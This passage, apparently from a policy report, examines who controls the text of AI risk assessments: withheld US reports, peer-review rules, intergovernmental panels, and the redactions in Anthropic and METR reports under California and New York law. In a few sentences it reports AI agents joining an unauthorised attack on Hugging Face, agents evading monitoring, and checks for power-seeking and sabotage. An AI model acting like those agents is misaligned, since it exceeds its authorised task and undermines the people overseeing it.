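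People familiar with the matter told Knight that NIST had withheld this and other AI documents because it feared a clash with the incoming Trump administration. One said that publishing had become very difficult even under President Biden. If they were right, nobody had to order the report's suppression because officials guessed what their next superiors would want, and an investigator would find no minister's veto. The companies and researchers who relied on NIST's guide were left without evidence of its faults.

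### The undisclosed framework for frontier models

In May 2026, according to The Star, the Trump administration was considering vetting AI models under rules with some similarities to the British approach. By September, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), it had an unpublished framework for deciding which advanced models companies could release. Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act and sued to get them.

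The government then handed over 132 pages with almost everything blacked out. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, could learn little from them except that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussion. Protect Democracy's lawyer said the organisation would continue the case and expected to agree on a schedule for further releases.

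Readers need the framework to interpret a risk assessment, although it is not one itself. Without it, when officials announce that a model has passed, the public cannot tell whether the standard was strict or lenient. Some secrecy is justified, because a developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to answer them, and a detailed test on biological weapons could give criminals useful information. But without revealing any test questions, the government could say who makes the decision, which kinds of risk they consider and how a company can appeal.

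Protect Democracy also has a remedy that readers of a private assessor's report lack. Under the Freedom of Information Act, a judge can read the withheld pages in private and order the government to release whatever it had no legal ground to withhold, though this can take years.

### Peer review rules for federal agencies

American agencies have followed a common set of rules on scientific review since December 2004, when the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the president, issued its Peer Review Bulletin. The rules become stricter as a document becomes more important:

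| | Influential scientific information | Highly influential scientific assessments |
|---|---|---|
| What qualifies? | Findings with a clear and substantial impact on important public policies or private decisions | Assessments that could have an impact of more than $500 million in a year, or that are novel, controversial, precedent-setting or of significant interest to other agencies |
| Who can review? | Experts who did not help to produce the work | The same, but the agency's own employees are normally excluded |
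| Does the public see the draft? | The agency decides | Yes, where feasible and appropriate |
| What must the agency publish? | The reviewers' names and employers, their instructions, their report and any reply from the agency | The same, with the reviewers' credentials and a compulsory written reply |

The reviewers' report must either reproduce each reviewer's comments word for word or describe the view of the whole group, including any dissent. The agency can leave out who made which comment. If the assessment is highly influential, the agency must reply in writing, explaining where it agrees or disagrees and what it will do about the criticism. The agency must also list planned reviews on its website, so that outsiders know about a document before it appears.

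A government evaluation of a leading AI model could easily count as novel, controversial or of interest to other agencies. If CAISI treated one as a highly influential assessment, the public would learn who reviewed it and how CAISI responded to them. But the bulletin exempts some national security work where review would interfere with secrecy or speed, and an agency head can waive or postpone a review for a compelling reason. Outsiders cannot enforce the bulletin in court.

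Another exemption, which fits AI testing fairly well, lets an agency skip the usual review of urgent health or safety findings. The bulletin gives the example of a clinical trial whose plan experts had reviewed before it began. AISI similarly approves its experiments and draft report before it receives a model. Independent experts could review the method without time pressure, and the institute could then publish the results within days.

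The bulletin applies only to work that an agency publishes, so NIST would not have violated it by withholding its red-teaming report. OMB can also decide on its own that an assessment is highly influential, which subjects it to a slower procedure. That power is useful when an agency wants to avoid scrutiny of weak work, but a White House that dislikes a subject could use it to delay assessments.

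### The chemical assessments that other agencies held up

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had a separate problem with its Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), a database on the health effects of more than 540 chemicals. An IRIS assessment estimates how much of a chemical a person can safely take in each day, or how much it raises the risk of cancer. Officials use these assessments, which are not regulations themselves, to set pollution limits and decide how thoroughly to clean up contaminated land. The Department of Defense and other agencies own some of that land, so a stricter assessment can cost them a lot of money.

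In the 2000s, OMB added two rounds of review by itself and other federal agencies, one before outside scientists reviewed a draft and one after. The EPA could not take an assessment further until OMB confirmed that the EPA had answered the comments adequately. The other agencies therefore had something close to a veto, although formally they were only commenting.

The GAO, Congress's auditor, examined the results in March 2008. It found that the EPA had finished only four assessments in the previous two fiscal years, although it had given IRIS more money and staff since 2000. Of the 70 assessments in progress, 48 had been under way for more than five years and 12 for more than nine. OMB had also made the EPA abandon five assessments meant to help the agency carry out the Clean Air Act.

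The GAO attributed only part of the delay to the extra reviews. The EPA had also postponed some assessments to wait for new research. New studies often appeared while a draft waited, and the EPA then had to revise it before continuing, which delayed it further. AI assessors have the same problem, but their drafts become outdated faster.

The other agencies' comments were secret, and the GAO thought this damaged the credibility of the assessments. A comment from the Department of Defense might identify a real mistake in a cancer estimate or reflect the cost of cleaning up its bases, and people can't judge which without reading it. In April 2008 the EPA nevertheless adopted a new procedure that kept such comments out of the public record, and estimated that an assessment could take up to six years.

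In May 2009, the Obama administration returned control of the schedule to the EPA. The agency aimed to complete most assessments in 23 months and began publishing written comments from the White House and other agencies. It finished 16 assessments in about a year and a half, but only four in fiscal year 2011. The GAO found that the early improvement came largely from clearing old drafts and choosing easier chemicals. Publishing the comments made the process more transparent, but the EPA still struggled to finish difficult assessments on time.

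The reform also did not protect IRIS from the EPA's own leaders. The GAO later reported that IRIS staff learned in June 2018 that they could not release documents unless the head of another EPA office formally requested them. A list of priorities published that December left out formaldehyde, which the programme had been assessing for about two decades. The EPA published a draft assessment of formaldehyde in 2022 and the final version in 2024. In July 2025 it announced that it would close the research office that ran IRIS.

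### When clearance is worth the risk

Other departments often know things that an AI institute does not. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre might recognise that a method described in AISI's draft would still work against a real hospital network. Lawyers might notice that the draft reveals evidence from a criminal investigation. Departments also need to be consistent, because businesses won't know what to do if one warns them of a new kind of attack while another tells them that nothing has changed.

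The same access lets officials change a conclusion for political reasons, sometimes a word at a time. Philip Cooney, a former oil industry lobbyist, edited climate reports as chief of staff of the White House environmental council under President George W. Bush. In 2007 a congressional committee counted at least 294 edits by Cooney and his colleagues to a single government plan for climate research that exaggerated scientific uncertainty or played down the human contribution to global warming. An official could defend almost any one of these edits as caution, and the pattern was visible only when people could compare the drafts.

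Uncertainty is common in AI assessments, so edits that exaggerate it are hard to recognise. The phrase "highly uncertain" in a warning about loss of control may have come from the researchers or from a minister's office. If the office added it, the aim may have been to correct researchers who were too confident or to make an unwelcome finding easier to ignore.

It would be safer to give each reviewer a power that matches what they know. In the imagined assessment of forty simulated networks, the cyber security agency could remove the description of the break-in method, because it can judge the danger better than the institute. A trade department that thought the warning about criminals would hurt the national AI industry could send a comment, which the institute would publish with its answer. Neither the agency nor the department could change the reported figure of fourteen. If the institute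 received no reply within two weeks, it could publish.

Officials would probably object that they cannot write frankly if the public will read their comments. The EPA's experience after 2009 suggests that agencies can work under such a rule, although some may have moved their more sensitive objections into conversations. A government could delay publishing the comments by a few months, so that officials would be less exposed during the immediate political argument but would still have to defend their edits.

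The institute's director also needs some protection, because a minister who can dismiss her or cut her budget can block a report without a formal veto. Only Congress can remove the head of the GAO, who serves a 15-year term. This makes it much easier for the GAO to publish reports the president dislikes.

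## Who controls the text of international assessments

A national institute has to satisfy only one government's ministers, but an international assessment is written for many governments that disagree about AI. It can support an agreement between them only if they accept its findings. Its organisers can let scientists decide the wording with advice from governments, as the International AI Safety Report does, or let governments approve the text, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the summaries of its reports. A new United Nations panel on AI also gives experts control of the text, but has explained less about how its process works.

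### The chair's final word

The countries at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 agreed to support the International AI Safety Report, and Britain asked Yoshua Bengio to chair it. The original rules, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), let the chair make the final decision on the report's scope, on who writes it and on its content, including the wording of the final version. Bengio has written that the IPCC inspired the project, but nobody at the IPCC has this power.

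The chair appoints the writing group and a group of senior advisers. A secretariat recruits the writers, convenes the meetings, collects comments and coordinates the resulting edits. It also advises the chair on whom to appoint and on how to make the text suitable for policymakers. Nine of the 14 people in the secretariat for the 2026 edition came from UK AISI, and the other five from Mila, a Quebec institute where Bengio also works. They have no formal say over the wording, but because they sort many comments for the chair, they can affect which ones he notices.

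Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. Thirty countries and three international organisations nominated its members for the 2025 edition. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026) lists 29 countries. The United States had a Commerce Department official on the panel in 2024 but is not on the 2026 list.

Under the 2024 rules, the panel meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts. The chair and secretariat try to reach consensus, and the chair decides if they fail. Panel members then receive a near-final version, and any member who still disagrees can have their dissent printed in a footnote or an appendix. The government wrote these rules for the first report and intended to revise them for later ones. Its page on the panel, last updated in July 2025, still mentions the right to record dissent.

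Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, used his right to record objections in the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024). He thought the tone was "excessively negative" and might convince policymakers that the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also asked for future editions to cover AI's effects on education and democracy, and called the lack of material on human rights assessments a significant omission. The chair could leave the text unchanged, and readers could see both the text and his objections.

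An objection of this kind may represent more than one person's opinion. Seoighe told Silicon Republic that he had acted as a conduit for Ireland's AI experts (*‘The stakes are high’: Global AI safety report highlights risks*, 2025).

### Comments from companies and civil society

For the 2026 edition, outside specialists read early drafts on their own subjects. The writers then sent a consolidated draft to the advisory panel, the senior advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society. Bengio and colleagues name about 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies that reviewed it, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers and the chair considered the comments and adopted them "where appropriate".

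The companies therefore had no veto. But the report does not include their comments or the writers' answers, so if OpenAI objected to a sentence about its own models, readers cannot tell whether the writers changed it. The groups are also not clearly separate. The civil society list includes NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry, and some reviewing organisations, such as SaferAI and GovAI, employ people who helped write the report.

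The UK government stated on its page for the 2025 edition that industry leaders had given valuable input and that the chair and writers had included feedback where needed. It also said there was "no industry or government influence over the content". This can't be literally true, because a company that persuades the writers to correct a sentence has influenced the content, even if the correction improves the report. The 2026 edition makes the more careful claim that the writers jointly had "full discretion".

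Governments also had influence. In his foreword to the interim report, Bengio (2024) thanked the advisory panel for helping to shape the scope and for commenting on the full draft. At the time, its members included officials from ministries in Kenya, New Zealand and Türkiye and from the prime minister's office of the United Arab Emirates. Japan's nominee worked for Sony, so at least one company was represented on the panel. Britain commissioned the report, provides most of the secretariat and owns the copyright. Bengio wrote that the British government had agreed to the writers' complete independence, and no public evidence shows that an official dictated any of the text.

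The choice of subjects matters here, as it does at UK AISI. The 2026 edition dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to focus on risks from the most advanced systems. Bengio said the change followed "extensive consultation" and that the narrower report would complement the UN panel's work. That is a sensible reason, but outsiders can't see who asked for the change or opposed it.

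The procedure also depends heavily on Bengio, who is well known for warning about catastrophic risks from AI. Readers who disagree with him may suspect that the report favours his opinions. Choosing advisers and writers with other views helps. Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser to the 2026 edition, and Sayash Kapoor, one of its writers, argue that AI is a normal technology and are sceptical of many predictions of catastrophe.

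### The UN panel's first report

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members took up their posts in February 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July, a few days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, said at the launch that the members had written the text in "about a month and a half", according to an automatic UN transcript. The report's figures go up to May.

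Members of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI serve as individuals and do not represent their governments. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) states that they had full discretion over what to include and that the report does not represent the UN's views. The panel can set up working groups and consult outside experts informally, according to the UN's answers to common questions.

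It is less clear how the members settled disagreements. Ressa said that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, and that the report contained "the minimum we all agree on". Taken literally, this means a single member could have kept a finding out. The report's disclaimer instead describes a broad consensus in which no member is expected to endorse every point, which would have let members include a finding over a colleague's objection. Readers don't know whether every member agreed to a given sentence.

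Ressa presented the report as worth taking seriously because it stated the minimum that 40 people from 37 countries had accepted. But limiting a report to what all members accept can exclude a well-supported finding that a few of them dislike, so a danger the panel left out is not necessarily small.

Governments argued about their role in the UN's AI panel before it existed. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a group of 134 developing countries, described the talks in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and to have more say in nominating experts, but richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution that did not set out how the panel's rules of procedure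 would be decided. At the IPCC, by contrast, a meeting of all member governments decides the rules.

There was more agreement that the panel should be independent of large technology companies, but Oweke counted four members whose main jobs were at such companies in the United States.

Bengio leads both the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report, and several other panel members have worked on the safety report as writers, advisers or national nominees. Because the two are not fully independent, the same conclusion in both reports is weaker confirmation than it would be from two separate groups.

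### Relying on developers' evidence

A week after the launch, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) published *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They pointed out that the panel had warned that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but had relied heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them for its claims about what AI can do. Their examples were benchmark scores and the estimate of how quickly AI agents are becoming able to complete longer tasks. They argued that the panel should have explained how it corrected for the source of this evidence.

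The criticism is fair, though "close to developers" covers very different cases. METR, the best-known source of task-length estimates, isn't a developer, but it depends on developers for access. A company that reports its own model's score has a more direct interest in the result. The panel had few alternatives because it doesn't test models itself. It could still label which figures came only from the developer and which ones someone else had confirmed. The International AI Safety Report needs the same labels because it also depends on published research.

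Tucker and colleagues also objected that the report presented broad agreement, although the panel's mandate was to document disagreements as well as consensus. They asked the panel to explain how it treats minority positions and to publish its replies to expert feedback. They also questioned its financial disclosures, which named the donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts, the conditions or the members' individual interests. The critics said none of this was evidence that anyone had captured the panel. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

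The panel has time to respond before its next annual report, which the United Nations expects to inform a meeting in New York in May 2027. The panel can publish shorter briefs on single topics before then, but Oweke notes that these receive less scientific scrutiny.

### The climate panel's drafts

The IPCC's 195 member governments agree on the outline of each report and nominate authors, and the panel's elected scientific leaders choose among the nominees. The IPCC does no research of its own. The authors assess published research and write long technical chapters and a much shorter summary for policymakers.

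The authors first send a draft of the chapters to outside experts. Anyone can register as a reviewer by declaring relevant expertise, so critics can take part as well as colleagues. The authors then revise the chapters and send a second draft to experts and governments, with a first draft of the summary. Governments later receive the final draft and comment in writing on the revised summary.

By the IPCC's count, the drafts of its 2021 report on the physical science of climate change received 78,007 review comments, or about 333 for each of the 234 authors. Experts sent 23,462 comments on the first draft, experts and governments sent 51,387 on the second, and governments sent 3,158 on the final draft.

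The authors have to consider every comment and record their response. They may reject a comment, even one from a government, but the IPCC publishes the comments and replies after it finishes the report. A reader can look up whether an oil-exporting country asked for a change to a chapter and how the authors responded. Neither of the two AI reports gives readers a record like this.

Each chapter of an IPCC report also has two to four review editors, senior scientists who neither write nor review it. They check that the authors have properly considered substantial comments and that the chapter reflects genuine scientific controversies. They advise the authors on difficult disputes and report in writing at the end, but the authors remain responsible for the text. The IPCC strengthened this role after the review of its 2007 report failed to remove a false claim about Himalayan glaciers.

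### Approval line by line

Government delegates then meet to approve the summary for policymakers one sentence at a time. The session for the 2021 report lasted from 26 July to 6 August. The delegates work by consensus, so one determined government can hold up a sentence. Small groups of delegates and authors try to rewrite the most difficult passages. The authors attend throughout and can refuse wording that contradicts the chapters.

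The delegates accept the full report as a whole rather than going through the chapters in this way. The authors may then adjust a chapter to make it consistent with the approved summary. Critics find this suspicious because they expect a summary to follow the evidence. The IPCC responds that the authors make only scientifically sound changes.

Delegates can spend hours on a single word. At a session in Madrid in 1995, the scientists' draft summary described an "appreciable" human influence on the climate. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait objected, and after a long discussion the meeting settled on "discernible". The new word suggested an effect that was smaller, or at least harder to see. But the summary still contained the main finding, that people were affecting the climate, and governments that depended on oil had agreed to it.

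*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared drafts of the summaries with the approved versions and found that government review and approval generally made them longer. This does not fit the common belief that delegates mainly delete what they dislike. But a longer text isn't necessarily better, because an added qualification can weaken a finding as much as a deletion can.

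Delegates sometimes delete much of the text. In Berlin in 2014, they removed almost 75 per cent of the text on international cooperation from a summary on ways to reduce emissions, according to Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had led the work on the chapter about that subject. He said some delegates also represented their countries in climate negotiations and rejected anything that might weaken their position there. Delegates at the meeting also removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, because such groups could affect arguments over who should pay. The deleted material remained in the longer report, which far fewer politicians would read.

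*Intergovernmental Expert Consensus in the Making* (Kari De Pryck, 2021) follows the negotiation of another 2014 summary. The summary's authors had prepared a box of information about the central goal of the UN climate treaty, preventing dangerous human interference with the climate. Governments could not agree on the box, and the final summary omitted it. These cases suggest that approval does the most damage where a scientific statement has direct consequences for a negotiation. AI assessments would face this problem if governments began to negotiate limits on particular models or on computing power.

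Approval at least makes political pressure visible. Philip Cooney could edit American climate reports in private, but a delegate to the IPCC has to argue for a change in front of the authors and the other governments. The independent *Earth Negotiations Bulletin* publishes an account of the session.

Small delegations have less influence in such a meeting. The session for the IPCC's 2023 synthesis report ran about two days late, and some delegates from developing countries had to leave before it ended.

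### The Oxford proposal

In April 2025, before the UN panel existed, Morse, Trager and Lall proposed a procedure between expert control and full government approval. Under their *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, a committee of 15 to 20 independent experts would write an annual report, and a council of 40 member states would then review it.

Any state on the council could add a footnote recording its disagreement. The researchers compared this to a country signing a treaty with a reservation about one paragraph. States could change the experts' text only if two-thirds of the council agreed. If all 40 states voted, an amendment would need 27 votes, so 14 states could block it.

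The same rule is riskier when the council votes on the whole report. The council would aim for consensus but could approve the report by a two-thirds majority. This would prevent one government from blocking publication, but 14 states acting together could still block it, or threaten to until the others accepted an amendment.

Part of the proposal would reduce this danger. Four expert working groups would publish their own reports as preliminary drafts during the year, and the annual report would build on them. If the council later removed a finding, readers could look for it in the earlier drafts. Morse and colleagues would also let an industry council and a civil society council each add footnotes if all its members agreed.

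The General Assembly appointed 40 individuals rather than creating a council of states. Oweke thinks that a panel completely isolated from governments could produce findings that policymakers ignore, while too much government involvement would damage its scientific credibility. Footnotes give governments some involvement with little damage to that credibility, because the experts' words stay in the text.

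### Speed, acceptance and pressure

The differences matter most when a government dislikes a sentence. Suppose a draft international report cites the imagined test in which a model broke into fourteen of forty simulated networks, and concludes that such models "give real help" to criminals. One government wants to change this to "could give some help". At the International AI Safety Report, its nominee can propose the change and add a note if the chair refuses. At the UN panel, the government has no seat, but a member who shares its opinion can argue for the weaker wording. At the IPCC, its delegates could refuse to approve the sentence in the summary until the other delegates found wording that the government would accept.

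The IPCC's procedure is much too slow for most questions about AI. The first outside review of its 2021 report took place in the spring of 2019, more than two years before publication, and a full cycle of reports takes six or seven years. The UN panel cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI agents can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that continued for two years, agents could complete tasks about 11 to 64 times as long by the time a report came out. The UK government-backed AI safety report took about six months to produce in its first, interim version, and two shorter updates followed in October and November 2025, between annual editions.

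Governments find it hard to dismiss the IPCC's findings because they have approved every sentence of the summary. The two AI reports don't bind governments in this way. The UK government expects members of the safety report's advisory panel to promote the findings in their own countries, but the members can't commit their governments to them. However, this arrangement allowed Bengio to publish the 2026 edition without an American nominee. If the report had needed the consent of every country that took part in 2024, the United States could have delayed it or demanded changes. The United States, whose companies build many of the most capable models, has not endorsed the report.

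Political and commercial pressure remains when experts control the text, but it may shift to earlier and less visible decisions. A government or company that can't edit the final text has more reason to care about who joins the panel, which subjects it covers and who pays its staff. The AI reports disclose some of these facts, but readers have little way to trace how a particular objection affected the text.

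The AI panels could publish review comments and appoint review editors, as the IPCC does, without adopting its line-by-line approval. The review editors need not add much time, because they could follow disputes while the writers were still revising. The panels could remove trade secrets from the comments before publishing them. If governments wanted a text they had all approved, they could negotiate a separate one-page statement after the scientists had published their report, so that a dispute over the statement could not delay the report.

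## What is redacted, and who checks the redactions

AI companies, assessors and governments remove text from risk assessments before publishing them. A reader may see a gap on the page but, unlike someone who has read the full text, can't tell whether there was a good reason for the deletion. METR has judged the deletions in two of Anthropic's risk reports, and it puts a statement about deletions at the front of some of its own reports. California and New York instead limit the reasons a developer may delete text and require the developer to explain its deletions.

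### Three grounds for removing text

A trade secret is information that is valuable to a company because its competitors don't have it. Suppose an assessor writes in a draft that the developer improved its model with 60,000 logic puzzles from a particular supplier. Competitors could then buy the same puzzles, but that wouldn't put anyone in danger, so deleting the sentence would protect only the developer's income.

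A developer can redact facts for security reasons if they would help an intruder attack the company itself. For example, the draft might mention that the developer's monitoring software stops for maintenance at 3 a.m. every Sunday. If the developer changes the schedule, it can then safely publish the old one.

The third ground for redaction is that a detail would help someone cause harm elsewhere. A consumer magazine can report that its tester opened a bicycle lock in under a minute without explaining how, which warns buyers without giving thieves the method. The assessor can likewise report fourteen break-ins and leave out the steps.

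The reason for a deletion affects who can judge it and how long it should last. A company knows best which of its secrets competitors would want, but it also has an incentive to exaggerate their value. An independent security specialist or biologist can judge whether a passage would help a criminal. Trade secrets in AI may lose their value within a year or two as methods change, whereas a biological detail could remain dangerous for decades.

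Embarrassment is not a legitimate reason to redact a passage, but an embarrassing passage may qualify for redaction on other grounds. For example, a description of weak monitoring could help an intruder and also show that the company was careless. Whoever checks the redaction has to decide whether the company could admit it was careless without describing the weakness.

### How METR checked Anthropic's deletions

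Before Anthropic published its pilot report on sabotage risk in October 2025, it gave METR the full text and the version it planned to publish, and asked METR to comment publicly on the differences. METR considered what kind of information was missing, whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for the deletions, how the company's legitimate interests weighed against society's interest in transparency, and whether any missing passage mattered to a point on which METR disagreed with the report.

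The last criterion is needed because a company that removes even one sentence, for a sound commercial reason, might deprive its critics of their best evidence.

METR found the deletions in the pilot report relatively small. Anthropic had removed technical details about how it filtered training data, how it trained its models and how they differed between generations, as well as the status of some internal research. Anthropic said it did this to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that the missing text fell into these categories, thought that publishing it would plausibly help competitors, and judged the deletions justified on balance.

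METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every deletion where it occurred. Readers can therefore trust that Anthropic removed nothing from a chapter with no marked deletions. If a company only stated at the front that it had shortened the report, readers would not know which pages had been cut.

One group of deletions did matter to METR's conclusions. Anthropic had removed information about how it ruled out dramatic differences in ability between Claude Opus 4 and two related models, one older and one newer. METR accepted that the details should stay private but asked Anthropic to summarise them. Anthropic then stated in the public report that it had given METR some details of how Opus 4 differed from Opus 4.1 and an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", a measure of computing power adjusted for better training methods. This told readers what kind of evidence METR had relied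 on, though not the figures themselves.

METR applied the same criteria to the Claude Opus 4.6 report in March 2026. That report had five deletions, each with a footnote. Anthropic said it made four of them to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR found these labels mostly accurate, but noted that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. It also thought the "public safety" label should mention operational security, meaning the protection of the company's own systems and routines.

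These corrections matter because readers rely on the labels to guess what is missing. Readers may be less suspicious of a deletion if they believe it protects only the public than if they know it also protects the company.

METR concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving public understanding of the risk. But it thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one of them with little downside. In both reviews, METR largely accepted the deletions but found a place where Anthropic could have disclosed slightly more than it had planned.

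### Information that was never in the draft

METR's criteria apply only to text that a company removes from a report, not to facts that the company never included. In private messages during the March 2026 review, Anthropic told METR several things that were not even in the full report, and METR did not judge whether each of them should have been.

Some of these messages changed METR's opinion. For example, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models. METR objected that this was weak evidence unless Anthropic knew the cause. Anthropic explained the cause privately, and METR withdrew the objection. Readers can see that METR had a doubt and that it was resolved, but they can't judge the explanation for themselves.

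In another case, METR published some of what Anthropic had told it privately. Anthropic had used an AI model to scan its training exercises for any that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed for 4 per cent of the exercises, and that staff had done a basic check of whether those looked more worrying than the rest. METR reduced its objection from significant to minor and included the 4 per cent figure in its review. A reviewer can therefore add to the public record as well as check redactions, if the company allows it.

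A company could avoid disputes over redactions by leaving facts out of its report and answering the reviewer's questions in private messages. The reviewer could guard against this by listing the subjects on which private answers changed its conclusions. METR partly does this by marking the objections it dropped because of private correspondence.

### The redaction summary statement

When METR writes its own reports, the companies ask for the deletions. METR publishes a redaction summary statement because it can't print a deleted sentence and explain why it disagrees with the deletion.

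At the top of the Frontier Risk Report, METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text noted otherwise. If METR had thought that something else important was missing, it could have warned readers by publishing what it calls a "qualified" statement. An unqualified statement can still accompany many deletions, because METR said it mentioned a deletion only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgment. The companies had removed "a number of interesting pieces of color", meaning illustrative details that supported the report's main claims, and METR did not mark where.

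Redacted details can matter even when the conclusion doesn't depend on them. A policymaker is more likely to remember a specific case of an AI agent evading monitoring than a general statement that agents sometimes do, and an engineer at another company might recognise the same behaviour in his own logs. If the report doesn't mark where text was removed, neither of them would know that METR had a more specific account.

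METR and Redwood Research marked more of the deletions in their August 2026 report on the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. METR explained that the summary statement covers only deletions the text doesn't mention, namely important ones that they and OpenAI could not agree how to describe. The statement was again unqualified, so a reader who stopped at the first page might take it to mean that OpenAI had deleted nothing important.

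The largest deletion the text mentions was of the agents' reasoning. METR's private report to OpenAI included more than 100 excerpts of unedited reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public report, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets, and used angle brackets within a paraphrase where they were unsure what the agent had meant.

The exact words matter because the investigators had to explain why agents joined an attack they recognised as outside their task. If one agent writes "this is probably allowed" and another writes "nobody will check", an investigator in a hurry might paraphrase both as a decision to continue, although the second is much more worrying. The brackets at least show readers which words are the agent's and which are the investigators'.

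AI companies often keep raw reasoning private because a competitor could use it to train a model. A hundred short excerpts wouldn't help much with that, though they might reveal something about how OpenAI trains its models. The report doesn't explain why thirty excerpts were acceptable but a hundred were not.

OpenAI removed smaller details on the same ground. It deleted some figures from the passage where METR described the transcripts as extremely long. It also deleted part of the name that one agent chose for itself, so the report calls it "PHASEONE[big]". Readers can still follow what this agent did, including assigning work to hundreds of others, but they can't tell why part of its name would be intellectual property.

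### What readers can learn from the statement

An unqualified statement from outside reviewers is useful evidence because people who know what was removed have said, in their organisation's name, that the deletions don't undermine the report's conclusions. A company that writes and redacts its own report without an outside reader offers no such assurance.

However, the statement covers only what is important to the assessor's conclusions, and readers may have other questions. Suppose that five of the forty simulated networks in the imagined test were copies of hospital systems, and that the model broke into four of them. The developer asks the assessor to delete the breakdown by type of network, and the contract allows it. The assessor's summary statement would still be true, because the conclusion that the model would help criminals with modest skills rests on the total of fourteen networks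 breached. But a hospital manager would see a success rate of 35 per cent, when the rate for networks like hers was 80 per cent.

The statement also can't cover evidence the assessor never received. If the developer had withheld the records of six tests, the assessor could still truthfully write that no important text was missing from its report. The assessor would have to disclose the missing records elsewhere, as METR and Redwood did when they described the gaps in their transcripts.

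Readers also have to trust the assessor's judgment of what is important. METR may have judged this carefully in the Frontier Risk Report, despite its reluctance to contest deletions, but nobody outside can check. The assessor could make the statement more informative by saying how many passages the company removed, on what grounds, and how many of those deletions the assessor opposed. These details would reveal no secrets, and readers could compare them across reports.

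### The rules in California and New York

*California SB 53* (2025) requires AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. These summaries can appear in a system card.

A developer may remove text from these documents if necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. In the published version, it must describe the "character and justification" of the deletion as far as it can without revealing what it wants to protect. It must keep the removed information for five years.

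A developer therefore has to explain both what kind of information it removed and why. A footnote that said only "trade secret" would give the reason but not what kind of information was removed. "Details of a training method, removed as a trade secret" would give both, so a reader could judge whether the missing text was likely to affect the conclusion.

The clause has a weakness that resembles the one in METR's procedure. California requires only summaries of risk assessments, and a summary always leaves things out. A developer that leaves an awkward result out of the summary has arguably redacted nothing, so it may not have to explain the omission. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A state lawyer would have to show that the omission made the summary misleading.

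California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The office must restrict access to staff who need the information, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public can't obtain them with a records request.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same redaction clause, with the same grounds, duty to explain and five-year retention period. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to keep an unredacted copy of their safety protocol and dated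 records of every revision, which would help an investigator see when a passage was removed. The final redaction clause mentions only the unredacted information.

New York also requires developers to send confidential summaries about internal use to a new office in its Department of Financial Services. The office has to agree to any schedule other than every three months, whereas California lets a developer specify its own reasonable schedule. The New York office can share the summaries with other government bodies, but they remain exempt from public disclosure. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Violations include a large developer's failure to publish a document that meets the law's requirements.

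Neither state's redaction clause appoints anyone to compare the public version with the full one before publication. The five-year rule lets officials make that comparison later if they have a reason to investigate. This may deter a developer from hiding something serious, but readers of a new system card have only the developer's explanation of the redactions. METR's procedure gives readers an outside opinion at publication or soon after, but a company can decline to take part. A state could combine the two approaches by requiring an independent reviewer to certify the redactions.

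### The European code

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drew up the safety and security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The European Commission says the chapter concerns only the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose what EU law calls systemic risk. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, or show this another way.

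The Commission's AI Office works with companies on meeting these standards, and the Commission doesn't have to rely on what they publish. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules by requesting information, getting access to a model or having a model recalled, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). European officials who doubt the reason for a deletion can therefore ask the company what it deleted, but the public benefits only indirectly and has to trust that they asked.

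### The two bird-flu papers

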